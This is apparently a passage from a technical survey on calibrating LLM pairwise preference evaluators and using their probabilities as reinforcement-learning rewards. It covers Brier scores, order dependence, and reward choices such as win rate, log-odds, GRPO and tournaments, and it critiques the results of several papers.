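In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train evaluators to predict a share, which they define as the average of annotators' probabilities of choosing y over a population. A share of 0.8 can mean that four in five annotators always choose y, or that every annotator chooses y four times in five. The evaluator outputs only this average. To also express its own uncertainty, it would have to output a distribution over shares, for example one showing that the share is probably between 0.7 and 0.9. Li and colleagues left this out because it might make training much more complicated.

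### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

An evaluator has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Across the comparisons where it gives its favoured response a probability of 0.8, that response should win 80% of the time. A single comparison can't show this, so the usual measure, the *expected calibration error*, groups comparisons into bins by the probability of the favoured response, often using ten bins of equal width. For each bin, one takes the absolute difference between the average probability and the fraction of comparisons that the favoured response won. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin.

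The *Brier score* is the average of (p − t)², where p is the stated probability that a response wins and t is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. It is computed without grouping the predictions into bins.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that an evaluator can tell clear cases from close ones, whereas the Brier score falls when it can. Suppose an evaluator judges ten pairs. It gives its favoured response a probability of 0.9 in five of them and 0.6 in the other five, and the favoured response wins three times in each group. The stated probability differs from the win rate by 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.285. If the evaluator had stated 0.6 every time, its calibration error would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.24, although it would have treated all ten pairs alike. An evaluator that gave the actual winner a probability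 of 1 every time would also have a calibration error of 0, but its Brier score would be 0 too.

### Why the training label matters

The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that stating the true frequency, and nothing else, gives the best expected score. If y wins with frequency f and the evaluator states p, the expected squared error is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

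The last term doesn't depend on p, so the error is lowest at p = f. When f is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.16, and stating either 0.6 or 1 gives 0.20. Cross-entropy is strictly proper as well.

An evaluator trained with a proper scoring rule learns the frequency of its training labels, which may not be the frequency that developers care about. Suppose developers collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority's choice. If individual annotators choose y 80% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 90% of the time, and a majority of eleven 99%. An evaluator that fits these labels perfectly will output 0.90 or 0.99, which understates how much annotators disagree. Training on one randomly chosen annotator's vote per pair leads to 0.8 instead. The right-or-wrong reward for reasoning evaluators pushes the output towards 0 or 1 even with single votes, because it isn't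 a proper scoring rule for the probability.

### Training evaluators on vote shares

Li and colleagues compared two ways of training an evaluator on 50,000 votes. For supervised training, they used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the evaluator to write the share of votes for the second response. For reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The evaluator writes a number p between 0 and 1, optionally after some reasoning, and software extracts p and compares it with the vote t, which is 0 or 1. The *Brier reward* is 1 − (p − t)². The *log reward* is log p if t is 1 and log(1 − p) if t is 0, with p first limited to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. An output with no readable number gets the lowest possible reward.

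The log reward penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier reward does. If the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.99 to a response that loses, the Brier reward is 0.02, compared with 0.75 for a probability of 0.5. The log reward is −4.6, compared with −0.69. The Brier reward gave better results on the main test, and Li and colleagues think this is because the log reward's heavy penalties can make training unstable.

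They proved that both rewards are highest when the evaluator states the true share every time (for the log reward, up to the limits of 0.001 and 0.999). Variation between runs lowers the expected reward, and with the Brier reward the drop equals the variance of the stated numbers. For example, if the true share is 0.8, and half the runs state 0.7 and half 0.9, the expected reward is 0.83 instead of 0.84. The Brier reward therefore pushes every run towards the same number, so a single run can be enough.

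Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than people, supplied the training votes. It compared responses from JudgeLM, an existing collection of prompts with responses by 11 open models. For each vote, the software drew one of seven personas, including a safety advocate, a champion of concision and an everyday user, and gave the everyday user four times the weight of the others. The share is the fraction of Gemini's votes, across these personas, that favour a response. People may split differently, and the main test can't detect that because Gemini also supplied the ten votes on each of the test's 1,000 prompts.

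The table gives results for two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Squared error compares the stated probability with the corresponding share of the ten votes. *Temperature scaling* leaves the evaluator unchanged and divides the log-odds from its letter probabilities by one constant, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out comparisons.

| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
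|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a number | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Untrained, letter probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Letter probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Supervised training | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Supervised training with reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
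| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest squared error on both models. Noise in the ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that error. Subtracting 0.025 from Gemma's squared error of 0.076 leaves 0.051, which is still a typical error of about 0.23, so a predicted probability of 0.8 could easily belong to a pair on which the votes split almost evenly.

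Although temperature scaling fits only one number, its calibration error on Gemma was lower than that of any trained evaluator. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues that their methods beat the baselines on every measure. Their calibration error is hard to interpret, however, because they computed it against the majority label and left out ties. If votes split eight to two on each of 100 pairs, and an evaluator always gives the majority's choice 0.8, its probabilities match the vote shares exactly and its squared error is 0. But the majority label agrees with the evaluator on all 100 pairs, so its accuracy is 1, its average probability is 0.8, and its calibration error is the difference, 0.2. Measured this way, calibration error penalizes an evaluator for reporting disagreement among voters. Squared error is the better guide, and it was lower with Brier-reward training than with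 temperature scaling, by a small margin on Gemma and a larger one on Qwen.

The supervised and reinforcement learning runs differ in both the method and the number of prompts. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. This model did better than the untrained model but worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each, so the variety of prompts probably explains much of the advantage. Averaging ten votes cuts the variance of a label to a tenth, but training can also average out noise across similar pairs, and extra votes on the same pair don't expose the model to new kinds of pairs.

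Two further tests compared evaluators with human votes. The first used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. The Gemma evaluator trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority in 73.2% of cases, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. This tests only whether the evaluator picks the winner. The second test, which comes closer to testing the probabilities, compared two versions of Gemma on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. The older version's win rate was 0.434 according to people and 0.366 according to the most accurate of the trained evaluators. The sampling error in the human figure is only about 0.017, so the evaluator was off by several percentage points even after averaging over 900 prompts.

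Li and colleagues also conclude that training preserved performance on tasks with objectively correct answers. Their Gemma evaluator scored 46.6% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of such tasks, slightly above Gemini-1.5-pro. But they don't report Gemma's score before training, so the result doesn't show whether training helped or hurt.

### When the order changes the answer

An evaluator that reads two responses together may change its verdict when they swap places. To measure this *order dependence*, Li and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and recorded the probability that the response in second place was better. That response is B in the original order and A in the swapped one, so the two probabilities should sum to 1, and the deviation

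d = p(original) + p(swapped) − 1

should be 0. A positive d means that the evaluator leans towards whichever response comes second. In the earlier example, where an evaluator gives A 0.86 when A comes first and 0.74 when B comes first, the response in second place gets 0.14 and then 0.74. The deviation is −0.12, a lean towards first place.

The next table gives the average absolute value of d and the percentage of pairs for which the evaluator picked the same winner in both orders.

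| Method | Gemma, deviation | Gemma, same winner | Qwen, deviation | Qwen, same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a number | 0.224 | 73.0 | 0.346 | 49.6 |
| Untrained, letter probabilities | 0.191 | 79.6 | 0.339 | 65.3 |
| Letter probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.124 | 79.6 | 0.195 | 64.9 |
| Supervised training | 0.188 | 83.8 | 0.183 | 82.8 |
| Supervised training with reasoning | 0.229 | 78.0 | 0.165 | 83.4 |
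| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.103 | 89.3 | 0.096 | 90.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.123 | 87.8 | 0.126 | 87.3 |

Before training, Qwen's stated probabilities favored the same response in both orders for only half the pairs. Training with the Brier reward raised this to 90%. Swapping the responses still changed the verdict for the other 10% and shifted response A's probability by about 0.10 on average, although Li and colleagues describe the order bias as nearly eliminated.

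The average deviation can mislead on its own, since an evaluator that always output 0.5 would have a deviation of zero. Temperature scaling lowered the average on Gemma from 0.191 to 0.124 by pulling every probability towards 0.5, but it didn't make any more verdicts stable. For example, if the response in second place gets 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the deviation is 0.6. Halving the log-odds changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.60 and reduces the deviation to 0.35, but the evaluator still picks whichever response comes second.

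Other evaluators vary widely in how often they keep the same winner when the order of the responses is swapped. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, reports that prompted language models on JudgeBench did so in 40% (JudgeLM-7B) to 85% (OpenAI's o1-preview) of cases. Both are older models. Evaluators that score each response separately kept the same winner in 99–100% of cases, which is expected even when their scores are poor, because they never see the responses in an order.

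### Averaging, swapped copies and consistency training

The simplest remedy is to run both orders and average each response's probabilities. Let p₁ be A's probability when A comes first, and p₂ its probability when B comes first. A's average is (p₁ + p₂)/2. B's probabilities are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, which average to 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2, so the two averages always sum to 1.

Averaging over both response orders makes the probabilities symmetric even when they are wrong. Suppose the true share for A is 0.8, but the evaluator gives A 0.95 in one order and 0.85 in the other because it overrates long responses and A is long. The average is 0.90, which is still too high because A's length is the same in both orders. An evaluator that always picks the first response averages 0.5 for every pair, which is symmetric but doesn't show which response is preferred.

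Averaging the two probabilities may not remove the order effect completely either. Suppose the evaluator would give response A a probability of 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39, if order had no effect, and that coming first adds 2 to a response's log-odds. A then gets 0.97 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, for an average of 0.66. The sigmoid is flatter near 1, so coming first raises A's probability less than coming second lowers it. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 1.39 if the position effect is the same size in both orders.

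Large errors appear to remain even after averaging over both response orders. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight language models score responses in both orders, averaged the results, and recorded a tie whenever the winner changed with the order. They used these results to compute Elo ratings for 55 models. The ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 28 to 63 points, depending on the evaluator.

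Training the evaluator on both orders of each pair, with the label reversed in the second copy, avoids having to run it twice for every judgment. The preferred response then appears in each position exactly half the time in the training data, so a general bias towards one position raises the loss. This discourages order dependence on the training pairs but doesn't guarantee that order won't affect predictions on new pairs.

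Li and colleagues trained all their evaluators with swapped copies and report no run without them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the Brier reward and how much from the copies. The copies alone were not enough. After supervised training with reasoning, Gemma picked the same winner in 78.0% of pairs, down slightly from 80.9% before training when it reasoned first.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train against such dependence more directly. They alter the order, length or formatting of a pair of responses while keeping the meaning, and use DPO to train the evaluator to prefer a judgment that ignores the change over one influenced by it. A later stage uses GRPO to reward a different kind of consistency, between scoring each response separately and comparing them side by side. These two methods agreed in 65.5% of cases after training, up from 60.6% for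 the starting model.

Their main results don't include how often verdicts change when the two responses are swapped. The nearest evidence comes from leaving out the DPO stage, which lowered agreement with human annotators on PandaLM from 76.8% to 75.7%. With about 1,000 comparisons, that difference is within sampling error, so the method's effect on order dependence remains uncertain.

### Correcting probabilities after the fact

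Developers can also leave the evaluator alone and correct its output. They collect labelled comparisons, fit a function from stated probabilities to outcomes, and apply it to every later judgment. Temperature scaling is the simplest such function. *Platt scaling* adds a constant:

corrected log-odds = a · log(p/(1 − p)) + c.

If p is the probability of the response in first place, and first place adds exactly 2 to the log-odds, then a = 1 and c = −2 removes the order effect with a single run of the evaluator. *Beta calibration* replaces the single slope with two:

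corrected log-odds = a · log p − b · log(1 − p) + c.

When a = b, this is Platt scaling. Letting a and b differ allows different corrections for probabilities near 0 and near 1.

This flexibility can be a drawback for preference probabilities. If the function turns p into q, it should turn 1 − p into 1 − q, or the result would depend on which of the two responses p refers to. Only functions with a = b and c = 0 have this property, which leaves temperature scaling. The added constant makes sense when p refers to a position and the evaluator is biased towards that position by a fixed amount, but the bias probably varies from pair to pair. When Li and colleagues tried *batch calibration*, which estimates the average bias over the whole test set and removes it, the percentage of pairs with the same winner in both orders rose by only 0.1 points on Gemma and 0.2 on Qwen.

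Kargi and Salinas fitted a one-parameter correction to human votes. Their evaluators graded both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the average difference in grades is the score gap s. The gap helps predict how people vote. When both the evaluator and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest gaps and 85% of the time at gaps above 4 points. But applying the sigmoid directly to a gap of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, which is far too confident.

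They therefore set the preference probability to σ(βs) and chose β to make the human votes as likely as possible, leaving out votes on the model they were about to rate. The fitted values lay between 0.36 and 0.60. With β = 0.5, a gap s of 4 gives a probability of 0.88. The calibration error of Qwen3-32B, the best-calibrated evaluator, fell from 0.14 to 0.03.

Their method, *Soft-Elo*, then computes the models' ratings from these probabilities instead of from wins, ties and losses. The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. For two evenly matched models, an error of 45.9 points means predicting that one wins 57% of the time, and an error of 17.9 points means predicting 53%.

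The hard labels had exaggerated the gaps between models' ratings. If people prefer one model's responses 60% of the time, an evaluator that slightly favours that model in every comparison records a win rate of 100%. All eight evaluators tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low. The correction narrows the gaps, but it can't remove an evaluator's preference for responses from its own model family. Kargi and Salinas also report failures with Qwen evaluators on other collections of votes, and they advise checking the fit again whenever the prompts or models change.

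The 2026 results for beta calibration are much less credible, although they look more impressive. Li combined the verdicts of many evaluators into one probability per pair, then fitted beta calibration to part of the labelled data. On JudgeBench, this lowered the log loss from 1.22 to 0.08 and raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. A correction that uses only this probability and roughly preserves the order of the pairs, as this one did, shouldn't be able to raise accuracy that much. It can move the point at which the verdict switches, but it can't identify which of the original verdicts were wrong. A likely explanation is that the data always coded the correct response as 1, so the fitted function only had to output a number close to 1. The log loss reported for Platt scaling on JudgeBench is also inconsistent, at 1.230 in one comparison and 0.012 in another.

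Li's theoretical argument doesn't depend on these experiments. An evaluator that picks the correct response 30% of the time is as informative as one that picks it 70% of the time, because reversing its choices makes it right 70% of the time. One can use labelled data to detect and correct a consistent error like this, but an evaluator with exactly a 50% chance of being right on every pair has no consistent error to correct.

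Even a good correction changes all pairs with the same probability by the same amount. Suppose an evaluator gives its favoured response 0.8 on 100 mathematics prompts and 100 requests for personal advice, and the favoured response wins 95 times on mathematics and 65 times on advice. It wins 160 of the 200 comparisons, so the 0.8 is calibrated overall and temperature scaling would leave it unchanged, even though it is 0.15 too low on mathematics and 0.15 too high on advice. If a developer then trains a generator mostly on requests for advice, the evaluator will overstate most of the preferences used in the loss. To detect this, the developer needs labelled comparisons for each kind of prompt.

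## Using the probability as a reward

The most direct use of a preference probability is as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers still have to decide which function of the probability to use. That choice is easier to judge once we know which generator the training is heading towards, and with a KL penalty we can derive that generator exactly.

### The generator that maximizes reward minus penalty

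Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = the sum over y of π(y | x) R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If we divide by β and write out the divergence, the two terms combine into a single logarithm:

J(π)/β = the sum over y of π(y | x) · log[π_ref(y | x) exp(R(y)/β) / π(y | x)].

The numerator is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't usually sum to 1, so let Z be their sum, and define

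π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Then J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). log Z doesn't depend on the generator, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best generator is therefore π*, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

In the running example, the rewards are the win rates 0.633, 0.467 and 0.400, the reference model writes each response a third of the time, and β is 0.1. The best generator writes A with probability 0.78, B with 0.15 and C with 0.08. Its score after the penalty is 0.549, slightly above the 0.547 of the generator that wrote A 80% of the time. With β = 1, the probabilities would be 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, close to the reference model's.

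For any two responses, Z cancels:

log[π*(y | x)/π*(y' | x)] = log[π_ref(y | x)/π_ref(y' | x)] + (R(y) − R(y'))/β.

So each reward gap of size β multiplies the odds between two responses by e, about 2.7. Real training doesn't fully reach π*, but the formula shows the optimum that the reward and the penalty together define.

### Log-odds or probability

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) treat the reward as a transformed preference probability. They apply a non-decreasing function Ψ to P(y ≻ y' | x) and average the result over an opponent's responses y'.

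If Ψ gives the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds that y beats y' are r(x, y) − r(x, y'). Averaging over y' leaves r(x, y) minus the average score of y'. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels in the formula above. Rewarding average log-odds therefore leads to the same generator as rewarding the evaluator's score, as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is meant to produce the same generator without reinforcement learning.

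If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is the win rate. This is the identity objective, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO) its name.

An example with two responses, y and y', shows the difference. The reference model is uniform, and the opponent writes each response half the time. If y beats y' with probability p, their average log-odds differ by log(p/(1−p)), while their win rates differ by p − 1/2. The table gives the best generator's odds of writing y rather than y'.

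| p | Log-odds reward, β = 0.1 | Log-odds reward, β = 0.4 | Win-rate reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 million to 1 | 32 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 243 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.99 | about 10²⁰ to 1 | 98,000 to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| 0.999 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 32 million to 1 | 147 to 1 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 148 to 1 |

At p = 0.999 and β = 0.1, the log-odds gap of 6.91 gives odds of about e^69, while the win-rate gap of 0.499 gives odds of e^4.99, or about 147.

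Using the same β for both rewards exaggerates the difference between them, because log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities near an even chance. The column with β = 0.4 corrects for this. The two rewards then produce similar generators up to about p = 0.8 and diverge only when one response nearly always wins.

### Why near-certain preferences defeat the penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this divergence is a flaw in the log-odds reward. They start from the formula for π*, in which the generator's log-odds between two responses equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The log-odds of a preference have no upper limit, so the reward gap divided by any fixed β grows without bound as p approaches 1. At p = 1, the best generator never writes the losing response, no matter how large the penalty is or how often the reference model wrote that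 response.

The argument matters in practice because small samples can make uncertain preferences look certain. Suppose the true probability of preferring y is 0.8 and three people judge the pair. All three choose y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), which gives an observed frequency of 1. With one judgment per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. A generator that fits such data exactly would rule out every response that lost its only comparison.

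Raising β doesn't solve this, because a penalty strong enough for the near-certain pair would suppress most of what the evaluator has learned about the others. With the log-odds reward, β would have to be 1.38 to bring the odds at p = 0.999 down to 147 to 1. At that value, a response that wins 80% of the time gets odds of only 2.7 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 under the win-rate reward.

The step from observed frequencies to rewards is weaker when there is a separate evaluator, because reproducing frequencies of 0 and 1 exactly would require infinite scores, which real evaluators don't produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning holds up better in practice because the evaluator underfits its data, which keeps the rewards finite and the generator closer to the reference model. DPO trains no separate evaluator, so it lacks this protection. For a generator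 trained against an evaluator, the danger is therefore an overconfident evaluator. If it outputs 0.999 where 0.9 would be right, the error does far more damage when the reward is the log-odds than when it is the probability.

One overconfident comparison can even change which response ranks first. In an example from the same paper, one response beats each of three rivals with probability 0.75. A second response beats one rival with probability 0.99 and each of the other two with probability 0.25. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO picked the second response at β = 0.1 because of the 0.99. But with a uniform opponent, the first response still has the higher average log-odds, 0.82 compared with 0.60, so their general formula does not explain the result. Changing 0.99 to 0.999 does reverse the order, because it raises the second response's average to 1.18, while the win rates stay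 at 0.69 for the first response and 0.50 for the second.

### What a bounded reward gives up

The win-rate reward avoids this problem by flattening differences near certainty, but some of those differences are real. Suppose that, against the same opponent, one response loses once in 100 comparisons and another loses once in 1,000. If the losses come from dangerous medical advice, the second response is ten times safer. Their win rates differ by only 0.009, so at β = 0.1 the best generator favors the safer response by a factor of just 1.09. With log-odds as the reward, the difference is 2.3 and the factor is about 10 billion.

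Neither number looks right for this case. A developer who cares about rare failures would want a factor well above 1.09, but using the log-odds requires an evaluator that can tell 0.99 from 0.999. Checking that takes thousands of labelled comparisons, because at 0.999 the better response loses only once in 1,000. The evaluators that Li and colleagues trained on vote shares had typical errors of around 0.2, so the last decimal places of their stated probabilities mean very little. It seems safer to use the win rate as the general reward and handle rare, serious failures with a separate test.

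### One half as a free baseline

With the probability as the reward, the policy gradient takes a simple form. For each prompt, the software samples a response y from the generator and y' from the opponent, asks the evaluator for P(y ≻ y' | x), and averages

(P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2) · ∇log π(y | x).

Like any baseline, the 1/2 doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π(y | x) averages to zero over the generator's own responses. This average is zero because the generator's probabilities always sum to 1. The 1/2 reduces noise most when it is close to the average reward.

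Most reinforcement learning algorithms have to estimate that average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training generators, uses a second network to predict it. If the opponent's responses come from the generator itself, no estimate is needed. Each comparison gives p to one side and 1 − p to the other, so the average is exactly 1/2 for every prompt throughout training. Against another opponent, the average may drift away from 1/2, which makes the gradient noisier but still correct on average. Order dependence also moves the average away from 1/2, unless the software averages over both orders or chooses the order at random.

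When both responses come from the generator, it can be trained on both using one comparison. If A beats B with probability 0.8, A gets a weight of +0.3 and B a weight of −0.3. An evaluator that returned only a winner would give A +0.5 in 80% of cases and −0.5 in the rest. A's weight would still average +0.3, but with a standard deviation of 0.4, so using the probability avoids much repeated judging.

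A generator's win rate against itself stays at 1/2 however good the generator becomes, so it can't measure progress. Each gradient step treats the opponent as fixed. The choice of opponent matters most when preferences form cycles.

### The case for win rate as the objective

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that some form of win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a generator from preference data alone. They set two conditions. First, for a single prompt, response and opposing response, the evaluation must increase with the preference probability. Second, the value of a mixture of generators must be the weighted average of their values. For example, if a generator answers like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its value must be 0.3 times A's value plus 0.7 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.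 They prove that the only evaluations meeting both conditions are averages of h(P(y ≻ y' | x)), where h is any strictly increasing function.

The result depends mainly on the condition on proportions, which one can reasonably reject. This condition excludes any credit for variety, because a mixture of two repetitive models is more varied than either of them. The result also doesn't specify h, so it gives no reason to prefer probabilities to log-odds or the reverse. Zhang and Ranganath add that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no penalty, every h leads to the same best generator. The choice of h therefore matters only if there is a penalty or preferences don't fit the model.

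Their experiments used Pythia-2.8b, an open language model from 2023, and two collections of human comparisons, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each collection they trained an *oracle* evaluator, replaced the human labels with its judgments, and used it to measure the final win rates. They therefore knew the true preference probabilities. They then trained generators with PPO, using the probability, its logarithm or its log-odds as the reward, with four values of β. The reward came from the oracle, from a Bradley–Terry evaluator trained on the oracle's labels, or from an imperfect pairwise evaluator.

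The trained generators' win rates against the original model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no transformation was consistently best. Averaged over evaluators and penalties, the probability did best on Anthropic's data, at 62%, against 57% for log-odds and 46% for the logarithm. On OpenAssistant, the logarithm did best, at 60%, against 57% for the probability and 56% for log-odds. Using the true preferences didn't reliably help, and with log-odds it gave lower average win rates than the learned evaluators did. One possible reason is noise, since each reward depended on a single sampled opposing response, except in the standard Bradley–Terry version, which dropped that response's score.

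Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well the reward was optimized mattered more than which reward was used. Training loss was clearly associated with the final win rate, while β, the transformation and the source of the probabilities were not. This weakens the practical argument for the identity objective, at least for a small model trained with PPO. The difference between e^69 and 147 in the ideal generator has little effect if training doesn't come close to that ideal.

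### Win rates inside a group

Since 2024, many developers have replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network. The software samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives each one a reward R. It then computes an *advantage* for each response:

advantage = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how much an update can improve the training objective by moving a token's probability away from its value when the response was sampled. Most versions also include the KL penalty.

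Win rates within the group fit this scheme because each response's opponents are the other samples. If the group contains A, B and C once each, the win rates are 0.633, 0.467 and 0.400. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.098, so the advantages are 1.36 for A, −0.34 for B and −1.02 for C. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself moves the win rates further from 0.5, to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.35, but doesn't change the advantages.

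That insensitivity is a drawback when the evaluator is much less sure. Suppose it moves every probability nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that A beats B with probability 0.53 and C with 0.51, and B beats C with 0.52. The win rates become 0.513, 0.497 and 0.490. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all a tenth of what they were, so the advantages are again 1.36, −0.34 and −1.02. The generator changes as much in response to three nearly equal answers as to a clear ranking. If the small differences are only noise in the evaluator, the generator learns from that noise as strongly as it would from real preferences. Correcting an overconfident evaluator with temperature scaling therefore does little for the training, because dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the correction.

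The division also removes the limit that made win rates attractive as a reward. In the earlier example with two responses, a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, now with groups of eight, the advantages in any group that contains both responses depend only on how many copies of each there are, and not on p. Reward and penalty then balance at odds of about e^26 to 1 in favor of the preferred response, for any p above one half. With the plain win-rate reward, the odds would be 1.1 to 1 for p = 0.51 and could never exceed e^5 to 1. Training may stop long before it reaches such a balance, but a developer who chose win rates to keep the penalty effective should leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, does.

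Many recent systems discard the evaluator's confidence even earlier, by asking it only which response in a pair is better. If the evaluator picks A over both B and C, and B over C, the advantages of A, B and C become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. B moves up from below average to average because its narrow win over C now counts as much as its heavy loss to A.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this information by repeating judgments. It samples four responses per prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, so a response's share of wins reflects how often the verdict changes. It counts only comparisons between responses of similar length, gives more credit to shorter winners, and uses no KL penalty. This training raised the length-controlled win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 52.4% to 59.9%. The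 same model also acted as the evaluator and was rewarded for consistent judgments, so the gain can't be attributed to the win-rate reward alone.

### Fewer comparisons

Comparing all pairs among eight responses takes 28 evaluator calls per prompt, or 56 in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the group into random pairs and judges each pair in both orders, which takes 8 calls. If the two verdicts agree, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. If they disagree, neither response enters the update. This filters out verdicts that depend on order, but a response's reward then depends heavily on its partner. B, whose win rate is below average, would get a full reward if it were paired with C.

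A tournament reduces the role of luck with a moderate number of evaluator calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight responses into four pairs, and the evaluator picks each winner using a list of criteria written for that prompt. Winners get a point and advance, so a tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. In general, a knockout among K responses takes K − 1 comparisons because each comparison eliminates one response. The second-best response still has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and earning no points, so the software repeats the tournament with new pairings and adds up the points. Three tournaments take 21 calls. Another version puts four responses in each call and keeps two, which takes 3 calls per tournament.

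Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports with web search, using a 72-billion-parameter model as the evaluator. After 600 steps, generators trained on separate scores for each response averaged 39.0 on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of such reports. The generator trained on win rates over all pairs scored 46.3, and the one trained on three knockout tournaments scored 52.3. Training took 11 hours with separate scores, 89 with all pairs and 68 with three tournaments. Even one tournament per prompt took 60 hours, despite needing fewer evaluator calls than separate scoring, because the evaluator has to read two long reports for each comparison and each round has to wait for the one before.

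The gain over all pairs is less certain than it appears from these figures. Yang and colleagues tested ten tournament settings, with one training run each, and the results show no clear pattern. The setting with three knockout tournaments scored best after 600 steps but fell to 47.8 after 1,100, while the setting with four rose from 46.3 to 55.0. The reported advantage of 4.52 points over all pairs is for the best of the ten settings. The ten averaged 47.1 after 600 steps and 51.8 after 1,100, only about one point above all pairs both times.

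Grading by a model that took no part in training gives better support. Among the 600-step generators it graded, the four trained with the version that puts four responses in each call scored 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for training on all pairs and at most 33.5 for training on separate scores. On a set of professional health questions, four generators trained on one-against-one knockouts scored 51.1 to 52.5 and training on all pairs scored 51.7, so the two methods did about equally well there.

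### Ranks instead of magnitudes

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, deliberately discard the size of the rewards. They argue that an evaluator trained on comparisons learns which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. Their method ranks the responses in a group and spaces the advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst, so A, B and C would get 2, 0 and −2. With a single-score evaluator, log-odds and probabilities then give the same advantages, because both rank the responses in the same order.

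Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes against a Bradley–Terry evaluator, on tasks that included summarization and chat. In the 8-billion-parameter summarization run, the ranked version matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and its responses at that point had a win rate of 0.52 against those of the finished GRPO model. Some of that speed may come from larger updates. By their formula, ranking makes the squared size of the gradient's random part 1.7 times as large for groups of eight, and they also observed that divergence from the reference model rose faster. A comparison with GRPO at a higher learning rate would help show how much of the speed comes from larger updates.

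### One comparison of many rewards

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested most of these rewards under one set-up in *MatrixReward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general instructions with eight responses each. Another model wrote three to five criteria for each prompt. Their own method compares every pair of responses under every criterion, which takes 84 to 140 calls per prompt, and stores each response's win rate on each criterion in a table. A criterion gets more weight if it is important for the prompt, separates the responses well and doesn't duplicate other criteria. The reward measures how close a response's weighted row is to the best values in the group and how far from the worst.

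The next table shows these results beside those of Yang and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable. GDPO is a version of GRPO that standardizes the scores on each criterion separately before combining them.

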